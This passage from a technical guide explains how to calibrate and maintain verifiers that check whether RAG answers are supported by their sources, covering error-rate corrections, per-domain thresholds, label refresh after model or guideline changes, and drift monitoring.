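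*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows a similar problem with a system that deletes low-scoring claims from its answers. The target was for 95% of answers to contain only supported claims, and the system achieved 95.8% to 97.2% across six combinations of model and dataset. But it kept only 4% to 31% of its claims and left between about half and nine-tenths of its answers empty, and empty answers counted as fully supported.

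Some teams combine several detectors and flag a response if any detector's score crosses its threshold. Each detector adds false alarms, so each threshold has to be stricter. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) gives a method that keeps the combined false alarm rate within a limit. The number of calibration examples it needs depends on the number of scores and the chosen error levels, not on the model or dataset. Li and colleagues judged answers by similarity to reference answers rather than support from a context, but the calculation would be the same for grounding.

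### Correcting a reported error rate

A verifier's flags usually give the wrong error rate for the system it checks. The verifier from the first example, with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, flagged 17% of claims when 10% were unsupported. If *q* is the share flagged, then *q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two medical statisticians published in 1978:

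*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In this example, the corrected error rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. If the verifier flags 24% of claims the next month, the corrected rate is 20%, so the error rate has doubled although the flag rate has risen by only 41%. If the verifier flags fewer than 10% of claims, the formula gives a negative number, which suggests that the estimated false alarm rate is wrong or out of date.

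The correction is only as good as the estimates of *d* and *f*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes account of this. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

√( *q*(1 − *q*)/*N* + *p*²*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*ᵤ + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*ₛ ) / (*d* − *f*)

*N* is the number of claims the verifier checked, and *n*ᵤ and *n*ₛ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims with human labels. The first term is close to zero if the verifier checks many claims, but the other two depend on the number of human labels. When errors are rare, (1 − *p*)² is much larger than *p*², so uncertainty about the false-alarm rate matters most. Labelling more supported claims reduces that uncertainty, although it doesn't help estimate the detection rate.

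Lee and colleagues report that about 200 calibration labels, half from each class, are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 when the judge catches 70% of incorrect responses, wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, and rejects 70% of all responses. This case is unusual because the corrected share of correct responses is zero, and much of the interval is cut off because it can't extend below zero. If the same judge rejected 50% or 30% of all responses, their formula gives intervals about 0.21 and 0.17 wide, respectively, with 200 labels, and narrowing them to 0.1 would take roughly 900 and 600 labels. In their tests on people's preferences between chatbot responses, average interval widths ranged from 0.18 to 0.27.

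An uneven split of the labels can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten labels from each class, and use it to estimate the judge's two error rates. They then set the split using this rule:

*n*ᵤ / *n*ₛ = (share flagged / share passed) × √(miss rate / false alarm rate)

Suppose the verifier flags 17% of claims, and the pilot finds two misses and one false alarm. To stabilize estimates from such small samples, the method adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class, which gives an estimated miss rate of 25% and false-alarm rate of 17%. The rule then assigns 40 of 200 labels to unsupported claims and 160 to supported ones. With the verifier's true rates, this split gives a margin of error of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for an even split.

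A team doesn't know a claim's class before labelling it, so it can only approximate this split. If it does so by labelling more of the low-scoring claims, it has to weight the results.

The correction can also be less precise than ignoring the verifier. If the team labelled 200 random claims and reported the share that were unsupported, the margin would be only 4.2 points. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to be more precise. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both classes, it requires a prevalence between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot data was accurate enough to meet the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

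The main reason to use the correction is that labels from one month can correct the next month's flags even when prevalence changes, as long as the verifier's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. The method behind GLIDE can be more precise but becomes biased when prevalence differs between the labelled sample and the new claims.

A verifier's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with people's. Arawjo found that statistical tests on uncorrected scores often showed differences that weren't real, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical ratings, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's free software, evalstats, gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also suggests using a model's scores only if they explain at least 40% of the variation in human labels, and considers a model too poor to use below 20%.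 The verifier in this example explains about 31%.

### One threshold or one for each domain

A single threshold can meet its target overall and still fail badly in one domain. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A method that is always right for A and always wrong for B is right 90% of the time. If 90% of a company's unsupported claims are about billing and 10% are about medication, its verifier could catch 90% of them without catching any about medication.

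Their solution is to calibrate each group separately. The software must identify a new response's domain without a person's help, then apply that domain's threshold. Separate thresholds are worth considering when scores behave differently between domains, as Reader A's did across the eleven benchmark datasets, or when mistakes are much more serious in some domains than in others.

The drawback is that six domains, at 59 unsupported claims each, need 354 in total, or about 7,080 random records at 5% prevalence. Each guarantee still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the six fails could be as high as 26%. For 95% confidence in all six together, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to 94 unsupported claims per domain.

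A domain with few labels shouldn't get its own threshold just because the software allows it. If a domain has ten unsupported claims and the team sets the threshold to catch them all, the team can rule out only miss rates above 26%. A different set of ten claims could give a very different threshold.

It is usually better to start with the shared threshold and check it in each domain. Twenty unsupported claims from a domain are too few to prove that the threshold works there, but they can expose a serious failure. If the verifier catches 90% of unsupported claims overall, it has only about a 1% chance of catching 14 or fewer of 20 in a domain where it works equally well. A result that poor is a good reason to collect more labels in that domain.

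In the meantime, the team can group the domain with others that have similar documents, response lengths and labelling rules. It should choose the groups before looking at the verifier's results, or it will tend to pick whichever grouping makes the threshold look best. It could also accept a weaker target, since 29 unsupported claims are enough to test for a miss rate below 10%. For a small domain such as medication, where mistakes are dangerous, people can review every response until there are enough labels to set a threshold. Their reviews also provide labels, including for errors the verifier would have passed.

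## When existing labels stop being valid

A label records whether one context supports one claim under one guideline, and it stays correct until the guideline changes. A threshold stays valid for less time because a team sets it for a particular verifier and stream of responses. Four kinds of change can make a dataset unfit for its purpose.

| Change | Are the old labels still correct? | What stops working | Repair |
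|---|---|---|---|
| A new verifier, version or setting | Yes | The threshold and the measured error rates | Run the new verifier on the old records and set the threshold again |
| A new generating model | Yes, for the old responses | The old responses no longer represent what the verifier checks | Label responses from the new model |
| New documents or questions | Yes, for the saved contexts | The old records no longer represent the system's traffic | Label records from the new material |
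| A new definition of support | Not all of them | Every figure calculated from the labels | Relabel the claims that the new rule affects |

### A new verifier

Replacing the verifier takes the least work, because the records need no new labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that a team can keep its human labels when it changes the judge model, as long as it runs the new judge on the labelled examples. The team cannot assume that the old threshold still applies.

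Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed, and the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score as one another. It still wrote a specific critique of each proposal, so a developer who read only the critiques would not have noticed the problem. The new Qwen version was more lenient, while the new Gemma version was, if anything, stricter. A team therefore can't assume that newer models are stricter and adjust for it in advance.

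Zhang and Yang separate three kinds of failure, which apply just as well to a grounding verifier:

- All the scores move up or down but stay in the same order. A new threshold restores the old error rates.
- The order of the claims changes. No threshold can reproduce the old verdicts, so the team has to measure both error rates again. They may have improved: the new Qwen and Gemma versions separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the old versions did.
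- Most of the scores land on one value. No threshold is any use, and the team should keep the old version or try another prompt. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of Mistral's scores.

They suggest running about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before the switch to find out which failure has occurred. The items should come from the team's own domain, since the Mistral version that failed on proposals could still tell code reviews apart. A team with a calibration set can run the new verifier on all of it and see the errors directly.

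Changing how the software runs a model can matter as much as changing the model. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models, using conformal calibration to choose sets of multiple-choice answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. In one setup on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings stayed the same after calibration. The average fell to 63.9% when the numerical precision or the temperature (how strongly a model favours its most likely answer) differed. Other mismatches did less harm, and some made the sets too cautious.

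If a verifier's score is the probability of "yes" rather than "no", halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds. A score of 0.70 (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 0.84 (49 to 9), so with a threshold of 0.8, the verifier now passes a claim it previously flagged. A team should therefore store the precision, temperature and prompt with every score, and treat the verifier as new if any of them changes.

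### A new generating model

When a company replaces the model that writes its responses, the old labels describe mistakes that the new model may not make. Godbole and Jia tested how well tuning a verifier on one model's claims carries over to other models. They took Bespoke-7B's scores for claims from RAGTruth's six models, tuned the verifier on each model's labelled claims in turn, and estimated the error rates of the other five. The table shows how far off the estimates were on average, in percentage points.

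| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Threshold tuned to match the error rate | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy | Corrected counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM news summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| MS MARCO questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Yelp business descriptions | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Tuning the threshold until the share of flagged claims matched the share of unsupported ones helped in all four parts. At that threshold, there are as many false alarms as missed errors on the tuning claims, so they cancel in the total. Precision then equals the detection rate, but both may be low. The method is therefore better suited to reporting an error rate than to blocking responses. Even for reporting, being off by 3.4 points is a lot on MS MARCO, where the models' true error rates ranged from 0.6% to 8.4%.

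Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse, probably because it weights the two classes equally no matter how rare errors are. The threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy can therefore produce far more false alarms than there are errors.

The last column uses the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the verifier's error rates measured on one model's claims. The correction failed worst when that model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which made the fewest errors overall. On the CNN/DM summaries, where only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims were unsupported, the average misestimate rose from 4.5 points to 65.6. On Yelp it rose from 17.6 to 52.8. The largest miss on CNN/DM was 86.5 points, where the formula returned 100% for a model whose true rate was 13.5%.

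With so few errors, the estimate of the detection rate is very poor, and the formula divides by the gap between that rate and the false alarm rate. If the team estimates a detection rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and the verifier flags 16% of the next model's claims, the formula gives an error rate of (16 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 175%, which the software caps at 100%. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the model with the fewest errors. The one exception was on MS MARCO, where GPT-4 had the lowest error rate and calibrating on it cut the misestimate from 16.5 points to 5.6. But calibrating on GPT-3.5-turbo, which had the second-lowest, raised it from 16.0 to 22.9, so the exception looks like luck.

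A second problem is that the correction assumes the verifier's error rates stay the same, as Lee and colleagues point out. A new generating model can change them, and more labels from the old model wouldn't fix that. On the same MS MARCO questions, Bespoke-7B flagged 26.2% of Llama-2-70B's claims and 4.3% of GPT-4's, while 3.6% of Llama's claims and 0.6% of GPT-4's were actually unsupported. The verifier's false alarm rate was therefore at least 23% on Llama's claims, even if it caught every unsupported one, and at most about 4% on GPT-4's.

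### Sharing one calibration set between models

Fiedler examines how this affects a comparison between two models, using answers to MMLU-Pro questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judge models read each answer's reasoning, without the final choice, and decided whether it led to the right option. This tests correctness rather than grounding, but a team working on grounding faces the same temptation to label one model's responses and apply the error rates measured on them to that model's successor.

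On the biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. When the judges' error rates were measured only on Qwen's answers, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other. Both 95% intervals for the difference (Gemma minus Qwen) were entirely below zero.

The first judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When two models share one set of error rates, the correction divides the raw difference by Youden's *J*, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction changed the difference from −12.7 points to about −33. The raw difference was in the wrong direction, and the correction made it 2.6 times as large.

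Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. A method like GLIDE's, calibrated on each model's own answers, gave the correct direction but estimated the lead at about 14 points, roughly three times its true size.

Fiedler recommends calculating *J* for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference, before sharing any calibration data. This check would have clearly revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind when the models were nearly equal. Small samples weaken the check further. With about 240 labelled biology answers from each model, the interval for the difference in *J* under Mistral Large was 0.33 wide.

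A company that changes models should label some of the new model's responses before launch. It can generate these responses by running the new model on saved questions and contexts. The old responses are still useful for regression tests and for checking that a new verifier catches mistakes the old one caught.

### New documents or questions

Updating a document doesn't invalidate the records that used the previous version. If the bank raises its fee again, "$12" is still the supported answer in a record whose saved context gives the fee as $12. But if the bank adds mortgage contracts to a collection of fee schedules, the old records don't test how the verifier handles those contracts.

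An unchanged judge's verdicts can gradually stop matching people's because the cases it evaluates have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift. A team that watches only for new software versions would miss it.

A change in the prevalence of errors can be enough to make a threshold stop working. In *HalluScan* (2026), researchers set thresholds for six detection methods on one type of question and applied them to others. Thresholds from question types with many errors had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such types, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions, where 5 of 200 responses contained errors. Flagging every commonsense response would have scored 0.05. The thresholds came from question types where flagging nearly every response gives a high F1 score (93% of the responses to scientific questions contained errors), so the result shows the effect of prevalence more than any difference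 in how hard the errors were to detect.

Guarantees about a threshold also assume that new claims resemble the calibration claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on systems that, like Rehman and Yeh's, delete low-scoring claims so that a target share of answers contains no false ones. They calibrated each system twice, first on 50 claims that GPT-4 had written and people had labelled, then on claims from the test model's answers to 50 questions.

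With the GPT-4 claims, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The shortfall was largest for mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they did so by deleting many true claims, which a team could easily mistake for robustness. The same methods behaved differently when the researchers changed the model.

The researchers also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, which sharply reduced the share of fully correct answers. When a quarter of the test claims were replacements, adding 10% replacements to the calibration data left the results far below target. Adding 25% brought the results up to the target, but many more answers came out empty. The team would also have needed to know the new share of false claims in advance, which requires labels.

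This kind of guarantee is unusually sensitive to the prevalence of false claims because it covers whole answers, and an answer with more false claims is more likely to keep one. By contrast, if unsupported claims become twice as common but their scores are distributed as before, a threshold set to catch 95% of them still does, although twice as many get through.

### A new definition of support

If a team that has accepted rounded numbers decides to require exact ones, some of its existing "supported" labels become wrong. Neither a new threshold nor more data will correct them.

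A stricter labelling rule can only turn supported claims into unsupported ones, so the team has to recheck its supported claims. A more lenient rule affects only the unsupported ones. In a dataset with 900 supported claims and 100 unsupported, a stricter rule could mean rereading 900 claims, while a more lenient one would mean rereading 100 at most. If the new rule concerns rounding, a search for numbers would narrow down the claims to reread, but no simple search finds every claim that relies on common knowledge. Tags for borderline cases, like RAGTruth's tag for statements that may be true, avoid most of this rereading.

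The team has to change the verifier's prompt at the same time. It then sets the threshold again and reports the results as a new series, because a jump in the error rate on the day of the change is not evidence that the system itself changed.

### Public labels and repeated testing

Public labels can become less useful even if the verifier, the responses and the definition of support stay the same. Anyone can download LLM-AggreFact's test labels, and model developers collect training text from the web. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that the models in their system, like those in every other system on the leaderboard, may have been trained on these labels. A verifier that has memorized some of them will do worse on a company's own claims than its ranking suggests.

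Repeated testing causes a similar problem without any leak, because a developer who keeps whichever rules raise the score is partly fitting them to those particular claims. Hobbs and Hinson report that their system, GauntletScore, scored 80.07% on the development claims they had used to build it and 79.26% on a fresh batch, which gives an idea of the size of the effect.

The researchers froze the system before running it on any test claims and committed a stopping plan to version control, with four checkpoints and a minimum standard at each. The program would not start if anyone had altered the plan. It then ran all 29,320 claims once, in random order, and nobody read the results for individual claims until the final score was fixed.

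The developers later found that a rule for comparing numbers had wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Removing the rule would have improved the score, but they left it in the reported system because they could no longer test a change fairly on the same claims.

The final balanced accuracy was 79.51%, with a 95% interval from 78.47% to 80.53%. That interval is about two points wide, while the top five published systems are one point apart, so their order could easily be due to chance. The running score rose from 79.03% at the first checkpoint to 79.89% at the third.

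One limit of the protocol is that outsiders can't run the system, because Hobbs and Hinson keep its code, prompts, rules, thresholds and component models secret. Outsiders can still confirm its score, because Hobbs and Hinson have released the scoring program and the system's verdict on every claim. Another limit is that a frozen system's component models may already have seen the labels in training. A company can use the public ranking to draw up a shortlist, then choose between the candidates by testing them on claims that none of their developers has seen.

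### A refresh routine

Routine checks have to answer two questions: whether the verifier has changed, and whether the traffic has.

To detect a change in the verifier, a team can set aside a group of labelled records and run the verifier on them every day or week. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) calls this group an anchor set. The records and their human labels never change, so apart from random variation, only a change in the verifier can alter its scores on them. In Li's tests of judges that rate responses, this method detected an unannounced change of model version in all 60 runs. The team needs to run the verifier on the anchor set often enough to notice a change before blaming the product for a sudden rise in flags.

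The anchors don't measure how accurate the verifier is on new traffic. If its results on the anchors hold steady while the share of flagged responses rises, the traffic has changed, but the system may be making more errors or the verifier may be raising more false alarms. To find out which, people have to label new responses. Most teams can afford to label a random sample of 100 a month.

The team should decide in advance what result will trigger an alarm. Suppose 5% of responses normally contain an error. If the team raises an alarm when at least 10 of the 100 responses it checks each month contain errors, it has a 3% chance of a false alarm in any given month and a 29% chance of at least one over a year. Raising the threshold to 12 reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5%. The team would then have an 84% chance of detecting a tripled error rate in the first month, but only a 30%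 chance of detecting a doubled one.

Checking more often without adjusting the limit causes many more false alarms. Li simulated a common practice, rerunning an ordinary significance test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's own method uses a test that stays valid no matter how often the results are checked.

A hundred responses with five errors say very little about the detection rate. Over a year, though, the samples would contain about 60 errors, enough for a basic test of the threshold if the system has stayed the same. A planned change is a reason to collect a larger set sooner, as is an alarm from the monthly sample. So is any of the following:

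- The share of flagged responses moves well outside its usual range while the anchors hold steady.
- Users start asking about a subject that the labelled records barely cover.
- Annotators keep meeting cases that the guideline doesn't settle.
- The monthly samples contain a serious kind of error that the calibration set lacks.

The team can stratify the larger set and concentrate on the material that has changed.

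The team should store the test set separately and log every use. The anchors shouldn't come from the test set, because staff will look at them every week. If another company hosts a verifier, that company has to receive the contexts and claims but doesn't need the labels, and the contract should forbid it from training on anything the team sends.

If a test result leads the team to change the verifier or its threshold, it can move those test records into the calibration set and build a new test set from recent traffic. This is easiest if the team has reserved part of each month's sample from the start.
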